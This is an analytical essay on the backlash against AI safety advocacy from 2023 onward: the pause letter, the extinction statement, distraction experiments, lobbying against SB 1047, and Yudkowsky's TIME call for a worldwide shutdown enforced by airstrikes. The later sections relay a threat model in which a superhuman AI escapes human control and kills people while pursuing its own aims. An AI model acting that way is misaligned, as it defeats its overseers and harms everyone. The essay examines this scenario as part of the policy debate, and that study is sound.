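# Extinction warnings, pause calls and the "doomer" label: what caused the backlash against AI safety

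## Three explanations of the backlash and how to tell them apart

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field believe that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Until 2022 they argued this mostly among themselves, with AI researchers and with wealthy donors. In 2023 they took the argument to the general public, and some of them made a pause call, which is a public demand that AI development stop or slow for a time. They gained an audience of millions, but also opponents. Commentators mocked them, companies lobbied against the laws they supported, and politicians came to use "doomer" as an insult for almost anyone who favours regulation. The backlash consists of all such actions that others take against AI safety advocates in reaction to their advocacy.

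People inside and outside the field disagree about what caused the backlash. If the wording was to blame, advocates can change it. But changing it won't help much if any prominent campaign would have met the same reception, or if companies were simply defending their revenue.

Most of the argument over words concerns how advocates frame the danger. Extinction framing presents AI risk as the possible death of all or nearly all people. Concrete-harm framing focuses on harm that people can already see or picture, such as lost jobs, harm to children or higher electricity bills. Security framing presents AI risk as a matter of national security, involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and rivalry between states. Advocates can use any of these framings to support any demand, from a reporting rule to a worldwide ban.

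### From quiet work to public warnings

Some early AI risk researchers had reasons for avoiding a mass audience, which Grace (2022) collected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* as that early period was ending. Many of her colleagues felt that campaigning for slower progress meant "defecting" against AI researchers who were their friends and whose goodwill they wanted inside the laboratories. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected a push for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers regarding safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Others thought the argument was too complicated for the public, since even professors were hard to convince, or associated slowing AI with sabotage and terrorism. Some also feared that publicity would speed up AI development. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls a 2013 conversation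 with leaders of the Rationalists, the online community from which much of the field grew. He asked whether a campaign about dangerous AI might inspire people to build it, and they agreed that it might. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI (2024) later wrote in a strategy update that it had mostly confined its outreach to technical audiences. Grace thought the public was easier to convince than her colleagues supposed. Strangers she talked to, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago, were often already worried.

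Prominent public warnings about AI followed within about six months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, voiced their fears publicly. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum later that year by asking attendees for their p(doom), the probability they would give to AI causing extinction or a comparable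 catastrophe. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 2026 the British nonprofit ControlAI was paying YouTube creators to warn their viewers about the risk. One such video drew 1.6 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 over two years.

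### Who pushed back, and at whose expense

Ridicule is the easiest kind of backlash to produce. It comes from commentators, technologists and sceptical researchers, and it loses advocates the support of people who would rather not be seen agreeing with cranks. The label "doomer" is an example. Opponents coined it, according to Landau-Taylor, and it filled a gap because the advocates had never settled on a name of their own.

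The charge of distraction is more serious, because many of those who make it want regulation too. Scholars and campaigners who work on discrimination, surveillance or labour hold that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and legislation away from people whom AI already harms. The safety field loses them as allies. Others soon took up the charge. In a 2024 letter, members of Congress complained that SB 1047, a California safety bill, was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, rebuts the letter in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), comparing its complaint to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods.

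Industry lobbying comes from AI companies and their investors, and it defeats or weakens bills. It now includes super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Partisan coding happens when people come to see a position as belonging to one political party. Politicians and partisan media are mostly responsible for it, and advocates can lose the support of half a legislature even if their message hasn't changed. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a left-right split both dangerous and almost inevitable. The gravest accusation is that extinction warnings encourage violence. Critics have made it since Yudkowsky's TIME article, which contemplated airstrikes on data centers, and it threatens the access to officials and donors that the rest of the field depends on.

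These groups of critics respond to different messages, and so do the people advocates hope to win over. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that polls find around 60% of the public concerned about losing control of AI. But AI has low salience. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, whatever their opinion on it, and they place AI well below war, climate change or unemployment. When salience is low, the paper adds, elites and institutions settle policy, so a message can win broad agreement among voters and still leave the outcome to lobbyists.

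A message can gain support among voters while losing it among officials. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht credits AI safety with latent public support and credibility among experts, and fears that a popular movement would damage both. His example is the vote earlier that year in which 99 senators struck down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that they did so because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. By his account, senior Trump administration officials already watch where safety groups get their money and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's large funders. If those funders had organised the calls to senators, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls. Leicht offers this as conjecture, and no one can check it, but it shows why a poll is a poor measure of backlash in Washington.

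### Publicity, message or stakes

According to the publicity explanation, any prominent campaign on AI risk would have drawn the backlash, whatever it said. Landau-Taylor seems a natural proponent of this view, since he thinks two decades of advocacy produced what the advocates feared. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Landau-Taylor says OpenAI's founders took their belief in the power of machine intelligence from the same circle. If advocates now persuade the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, he expects the government to push the research forward for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt.

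The harm he describes is faster AI, caused by people who found the message convincing. His history is some evidence that publicity can backfire, but it does little to explain why other people turned hostile. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* instead blames poor decisions by the field's leaders, such as the botched attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in November 2023.

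Leicht better represents this view. He writes that "a movement creates ammunition" because rousing the public takes uncomfortable alliances, brings association with extreme positions and produces some overzealous communication, and opponents can pin every misstep on the whole field. That would be true of any broad movement, whatever its slogan. He also doubts that a broad movement could stay on its subject, because useful safety policies keep changing while a crowd needs a fixed demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found many others sceptical that striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence could agree on a single aim. But Leicht makes an exception for narrow groups with a cause of their own, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If a narrower subject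 reduces the damage, he has conceded part of the case that content matters.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, instead thinks that outsiders react to an accumulation of power through money raised, influence gained in governments and research withheld from release. They do so "regardless of stated motivations", which makes wording secondary. Quiet work of this kind would provoke them too, and Ngo recommends informing the public as the less threatening course. The purest version of the publicity explanation comes from a reader who later reviewed his essay. The reader argues that under the American electoral system, an issue that gains salience becomes polarised by default, so advocates must trade salience against polarisation however tactfully they speak.

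The message explanation is that particular words, demands or numbers drew the backlash and that others would have drawn less. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of them at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, argue against extinction framing on psychological grounds. They say that people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves, and that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unreal. They add that people engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The 1983 film *The Day After* did move public opinion on nuclear war, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the destroyed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory then, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. When they tested messages on six themes, extinction came last.

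All of this is evidence of indifference rather than hostility, and people who are indifferent to a warning do not lobby against it. The proposed link to the backlash is that if extinction framing fails to rouse the public, AI stays low in salience and the technology lobby gets its way. On that account, the message left advocates without public support when the industry attacked, but it need not have caused the attack. Byrnes's fear that advocates would make enemies of AI researchers is closer to the strong form of the explanation, though he expected the demand to slow research to give as much offence as any description of the risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers a more recent version of the practical advice, which is to begin with job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. The field has long resisted this for fear that such issues would push extinction risk out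 of legislation altogether.

The stakes explanation is that opponents reacted to what the proposed rules would cost them and used the wording as a weapon. Lessig argues this from the case of SB 1047. The bill required the developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols against mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the large companies said they already had such protocols. The bill added enforcement, through outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Lessig concludes that the companies wanted safety to remain optional, and he sees in the fight "the same-as-it-ever-was power of money in American politics". *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, also holds the industry responsible. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, hardly fits the picture of a doomer either.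 The Nation (2024) described him as a business-friendly moderate who calls himself pro-AI.

Two facts in Lessig's own account are hard to explain by money alone. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, judged that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs. And the members of Congress who complained of "hypothetical existential risks" were attacking something that the bill did not directly address. Lessig thinks they made a bad argument for a conclusion that suited the industry. But their letter could also be explained by the message, since the extinction warnings of 2023 may already have led legislators to read existential risk into any safety bill, whatever its text.

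### What would tell them apart

The explanations part company when one thing changes and the rest holds still.

| What changes | Publicity explanation | Message explanation | Stakes explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same demand | Backlash persists if the campaign is as prominent as before | Backlash shrinks | Lobbying persists and opponents find another line of attack |
| New demand, same claim about the risk | Little change | Ridicule of the claim persists; anger at the old demand fades | Lobbying falls or rises with the cost of the rules |
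| Same message, later year | Backlash follows the amount of attention | Similar reception, unless events have changed how the words sound | Backlash follows the money at risk and the nearness of a binding law |

Real cases are harder to classify. Milder wording usually attracts less coverage, so a campaign that softens its language may meet less hostility only because fewer people hear about it. A pause call may both offend people with its wording and cost companies money, and its reception alone cannot show which of these caused the backlash. Mixed cases tell us more, such as a modest rule whose backers talk of extinction, or an expensive one whose backers talk only of children. It is also quite possible that different kinds of backlash have different causes, with ridicule provoked by the language and lobbying by the expense. It would then be more useful to estimate how much of the backlash's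 total harm each cause accounts for.

Comparing the years before and after 2023 cannot show which explanation is right, because the proposed causes all appeared together. Before ChatGPT, the field had little publicity, few listeners for its extinction message and hardly any binding law in prospect, so all three explanations predict the lack of a backlash. Within about two years it had publicity, an audience and the prospect of binding law, while the companies' revenue grew quickly and gave them more reason to fight. AI safety also suffered unrelated damage in this period. Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading donor to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funded much of the field, was arrested for fraud in December 2022, and Leicht thinks this badly hurt AI safety. MIRI also turned to the public partly because people had begun to listen, so the audience had changed before the campaign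 got going. Closer comparisons are more useful, such as two bills by the same senator in consecutive years, or the same warning issued in 2023 and again in 2026.

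## The two open letters of 2023: a six-month pause and one sentence on extinction

Two public warnings from 2023 allow a closer comparison. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which did not contain the word "extinction". In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement about extinction that demanded no policy. Several people signed both. The May statement should have been received better than the March letter if the pause call put people off, and worse if the prospect of extinction did.

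### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week before its release. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

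The institute also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. To support the pause, it cited OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to turn into a rule. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, gave a partial answer. It said that most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It implied that the threshold was the computation used to train GPT-4 but gave no number. A laboratory preparing a model of about that size could not have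 known whether the pause covered it. This lack of clarity was one of the complaints that Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, made in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

Some critics accepted the warning and objected only to the pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an essay from the time, grants that job losses, misinformation and loss of control are real risks, but argues that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly have held back OpenAI while other companies, many of them employers of signatories, improved their own models. Elon Musk's signature sharpened this complaint because he had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed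 donor. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that he found the suspicion "quite hilarious". The institute also argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. That may have been true of distant followers, but the institute itself described the leading laboratories as locked in a race, where six months could matter a great deal.

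The institute described the danger in four questions, asking whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two concern harms that are easy to picture, but critics still attacked the letter as being about the apocalypse. Within days, Reuters reported, they were accusing the institute of putting imagined catastrophes ahead of racist and sexist bias in existing systems. Leaving out the word "extinction" did little to prevent this criticism, because the institute had worked on extreme risks since 2014 and its question about nonhuman minds left little doubt about what it feared.

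Bengio signed, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. News reports gave more space to business celebrities. Fortune (2023) opened with Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, but its head, Demis Hassabis, did not, and neither did Altman.

Reports of fake signatures soon followed. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the official release. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's officers, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After the release, Altman's name came back and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'...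 Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, reported that the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter, also appeared. The institute blamed an early leak and malicious entries, and stopped displaying new names until it could check them.

Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. Neither the extinction framing nor the pause call caused this distrust. It fits Leicht's view that public campaigns give opponents ammunition, but the institute could have avoided it by confirming each name before displaying it.

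### Why people signed a demand they did not expect to win

Critics tended to treat the signatories as a bloc of people who feared the end of the world and wanted AI halted. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of them what they thought. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the study was coursework that was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through a form.

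Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority also did not envision the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about, the fear that critics found so objectionable. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He argued that nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if they carried even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

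The interviewees themselves worried mostly about more immediate harms, the same ones that the letter's fiercest critics accused it of ignoring. Most brought up lost jobs. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to stage false kidnappings. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that Kenyan workers filter disturbing content for Meta on low pay and without psychological support. Others worried about the power of a few large companies.

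The signatories wanted attention. Perilli called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted" from the press and regulators. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been happy with a failed moratorium if the public had noticed the risks and the options for regulation. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. For such people, a demand that nobody expected to succeed was a way to get publicity. That makes it harder to blame the backlash on the pause call alone, since its boldness may also have brought the coverage.

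The sample is small, and the people who answered may have been those most eager to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also held most of their interviews in April and May, after weeks of criticism, when signatories had reason to stress their distance from the text. Even so, Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed a public demand that they thought was wrong. The text represented the coalition behind it poorly, and opponents could answer it without addressing the coalition's more ordinary concerns.

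### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety released its 22-word statement on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. On its *Statement on AI Risk* page, the center explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show them how many experts shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a further reason for brevity in Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. In a longer text, he said, the core message can get lost and "people might object to small details".

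The pause letter cited Hendrycks's research, and he stood by the letter's contents when other researchers the institute had cited complained to Reuters.

This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Hinton and senior people at Microsoft. Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed the March letter and signed again. Bill Gates, whose name someone had forged in March, also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Musk and Wozniak did not sign, nor did anyone from Meta's leadership.

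Officials responded to both documents, mostly with statements. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, but the group's president had signed the letter and so already supported a pause.

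After the May statement, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, but that a federal research plan now called for work on existential risk. But governments take longer than a week to write such plans, so the change in tone more probably reflects a spring of public discussion to which the pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the statement all contributed.

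Both letters drew wide press coverage and wide suspicion of the signatories' motives. People suspected Musk of using the March letter to slow a competitor, and executives of using the May one as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) has the words "is it a marketing ploy" in its web address. Meyer, a columnist at Fortune, thought the May letter's lack of detail had helped persuade Altman and Anthropic's leaders to sign, since it exaggerated the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it.

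| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger described | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction |
| Demand | Six-month pause, or a government moratorium, plus new regulation | Priority for the risk, with no policy |
| Blame | Laboratories in an "out-of-control race" | None |
| Altman and Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed |
| Suspected motive | Slowing OpenAI | Advertising AI |
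| Charge of distracting from present harm | Yes | Yes |

The heads of the companies apparently had something to lose by backing a pause, but not by using the word "extinction". Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarks that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but it drops the pause. This favours the stakes explanation, at least for the people whose products the pause would have delayed. It does not show how their companies would have responded to a bill, because the institute could not enforce its request and they were free to carry on.

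Other differences could have produced the same result. The institute had told the public that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, so Altman would have been signing a criticism of himself. Hinton signed only the May statement, perhaps because he had worked at Google until shortly before it and, as Meyer notes, had avoided criticising companies while he was there. The two organisations had different donors and reputations, and the center could learn from the institute's trouble with forged names. Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared within days of the pause letter, so some readers may have confused the two demands. The public had also had two months to get used to the subject by the time the center released its statement.

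Comparing the two letters also doesn't isolate the effect of demanding a pause. The institute's letter demanded one and discussed loss of control, which is most of what people mean by extinction risk. The center's statement dropped the demand and made the danger more explicit. Neither group published a pause call based only on present harms, which would be needed to measure the demand's effect by itself. At most, the comparison shows that naming extinction did not keep powerful signatories away, and that omitting the word did not win over the scholars who object to talk of extinction.

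### The charge that extinction talk distracts

The institute had supported the pause letter's claim that AI poses "profound risks" by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The paper, by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, warned of a quite different set of risks. The four scholars published a reply on 31 March, within days of the letter's release, through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

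They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" came from longtermism, a school of thought concerned with the far future, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harms AI systems cause now. Those harms included the exploitation of workers, the taking of data for private profit, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that people who picture an AI system as an agent with a mind may blame the system for damage that its makers caused. The four wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do.

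DAIR overstated one part of its case when it said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms". The Future of Life Institute had asked about propaganda, jobs and the power of unelected executives, though it did not mention exploited workers or the taking of data. The four authors also objected to a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies society had paused because of "potentially catastrophic effects", because eugenics had done real harm. Avoiding mistakes of that sort is presumably why Hendrycks wanted a one-sentence statement.

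Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute called present harms "deeply concerning" and listed regulations it had supported to address them, including the European Union's AI Act. In June, the Center for AI Safety went a little further, using its newsletter to back two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group associated with the critics. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, whether a breach of copyright or a chemical weapon, and the other would let people override an AI system's decisions. These proposals serve both camps, which suggests that much of the quarrel was about emphasis rather than what the law should contain.

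The charge spread anyway. On the day of the May statement, Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harm done by corporations and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In June, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, quotes Nature and the Post in his essay *Big bang, low bar* as examples of critics who want to push the subject aside.

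The worry that misguided fears about AI might divert resources is older than either letter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it back to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Bender, too, had held her view long before the May statement. The warnings of 2023 gave these critics a much larger audience and a reason to speak, but did not create the disagreement. A strong version of the publicity explanation looks doubtful for this group, because they objected to the subject when few people outside the field had heard of it.

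*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the charge of distraction by breaking it into causal steps. In one version, talk of extinction raises hype and investment in AI, and these draw attention away from present harm. The paper suggests a simpler sequence in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry. Even if talk of extinction brought in money, more investment need not reduce concern about bias or fraud. The paper gives more support to the critics' view of technology executives. Executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation may well distract from the harm their products do, though it remains unclear whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

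### Three experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harm. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants from a commercial survey panel, none of whom took part in more than one experiment. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States.

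Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines with short introductory texts, each group on a different topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In the first experiment, the researchers had asked only about capability. They added the other two questions because they came to suspect that people's answers about capability mixed likelihood with impact.

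The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing, in points on the scale shown. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, three or four of those would appear confirmed by luck alone, so the researchers adjusted their tests for the number of hypotheses. An asterisk marks results that pass the 5% standard after the adjustment.

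| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

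The headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The change was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it appeared in both experiments that used that scale. Concern about present harm did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose. In the third, participants in every group rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm and thought AI more capable of causing it, but they expected the two to have about equal impact.

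One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the result narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the earlier one. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so a drop confined to the United Kingdom would fit both results. The article's title is more definite than its evidence supports. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and when the University of Zurich announced the work, Hoes said only that discussion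 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The timing of the experiments is another reason for caution, because by 2024 anyone who followed the news had heard a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already lowered concern about bias or lost jobs in 2023, they would have affected the control group as much as the others, and an experiment that added five more headlines could not detect the effect. The experiments also measured ratings shortly after a brief exposure, and people can rate every danger highly without having to give anything up.

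Legislative committees have a limited number of hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so time or money that goes to research on loss of control may be taken from work on discrimination. This version of the distraction charge matters most to the critics, and a survey of the public does not test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can keep documented social and environmental harms out of view. To settle the matter, someone would have to follow grants, hearings and draft laws over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

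Whether the charge is true may matter less to the backlash than how useful it is to critics. Members of Congress repeated a version of it against SB 1047 in 2024, before Hoes and Gilardi had published their experiments. The experiments give advocates a decent answer to the claim that extinction framing makes the public indifferent to present harm, but they did not measure whether the framing makes anyone hostile to the people who use it.

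### What came of the pause call

The six months passed without a pause, and laboratories later trained far more powerful systems. Some signatories had hoped that companies would at least slow down. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec in April 2023 that he thought they had, though he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Perilli did not expect people to slow down when they had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task.

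The institute's early FAQs described the pause as a way to "channel the political will" for measures that would take much longer than six months. The students, Struckman and Kupiec, were inclined to agree. They credited the letter with helping to make AI's risks almost as mainstream as AI itself, and commended the institute for offering a concrete proposal that had brought together people who disagreed about nearly everything else. DAIR was dismayed by the letter's success, and regretted both the number of computing professionals who had signed it and the favourable press it received.

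The public was receptive to the warning that spring. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. People can believe this without wanting development to stop, but the figure suggests that the ridicule came from a narrower group than the general public.

In October 2025 the institute went further than the six-month pause and published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces. The new text was about as short as the extinction statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building them.

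## The TIME article on airstrikes and the charge of encouraging violence

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter and explained why in an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, as the Future of Life Institute released the letter. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. He then listed the measures he thought would be enough. One of them mentioned airstrikes, and much of the reaction was to that item alone.

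### Why six months was too little

The pause letter warned about AI that can compete with people at ordinary tasks. Yudkowsky was more worried about AI that is smarter than people. He thought nobody could calculate in advance which level is dangerous, so a laboratory might pass it without noticing. If someone built such a system with anything like current methods, he expected everyone on Earth to die. He thought the system could kill people without hating them, because it would pursue its own aims and not care about them. People would lose any conflict with something that thinks much faster and better than they do.

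He allowed that people could in principle build a superhuman AI and survive, if they prepared well enough. More than 60 years had passed between the first research on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also argued that people could not learn from a serious failure, as engineers usually do, because the first one would kill everyone.

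Yudkowsky also didn't think the laboratories had a workable plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and he thought DeepMind had no plan at all. He didn't expect researchers to stop voluntarily either. He wrote that many of them feared a catastrophe but assumed others would carry on if they quit. He therefore thought someone outside the industry would have to stop them all at once.

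How drastic a remedy someone supports depends largely on how sure they are that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky called it the obvious outcome. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can accept most of what he says about the race between laboratories and still want a much milder remedy, because they must also weigh the deaths that a war over AI might cause.

### The worldwide shutdown and its enforcement

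Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all new large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for their own agencies or armed forces. They would shut down the large clusters of chips (GPUs) that companies use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. He considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

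This list ends with the airstrike sentence. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the member states to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph he asked governments to put preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk from large training runs.

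Defenders have described this as ordinary treaty enforcement, which is only partly right. Governments would be using force to uphold an international agreement, but the country they bombed would not have signed it, and such agreements mostly bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky accepted this point two days later and agreed that an alliance that threatened outsiders this way would be doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and Yudkowsky wanted the threat to hold even against countries that did.

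The idea of striking data centers did not stay confined to him, since a 2025 paper on deterrence between rival states also discusses it.

### How readers understood the sentence

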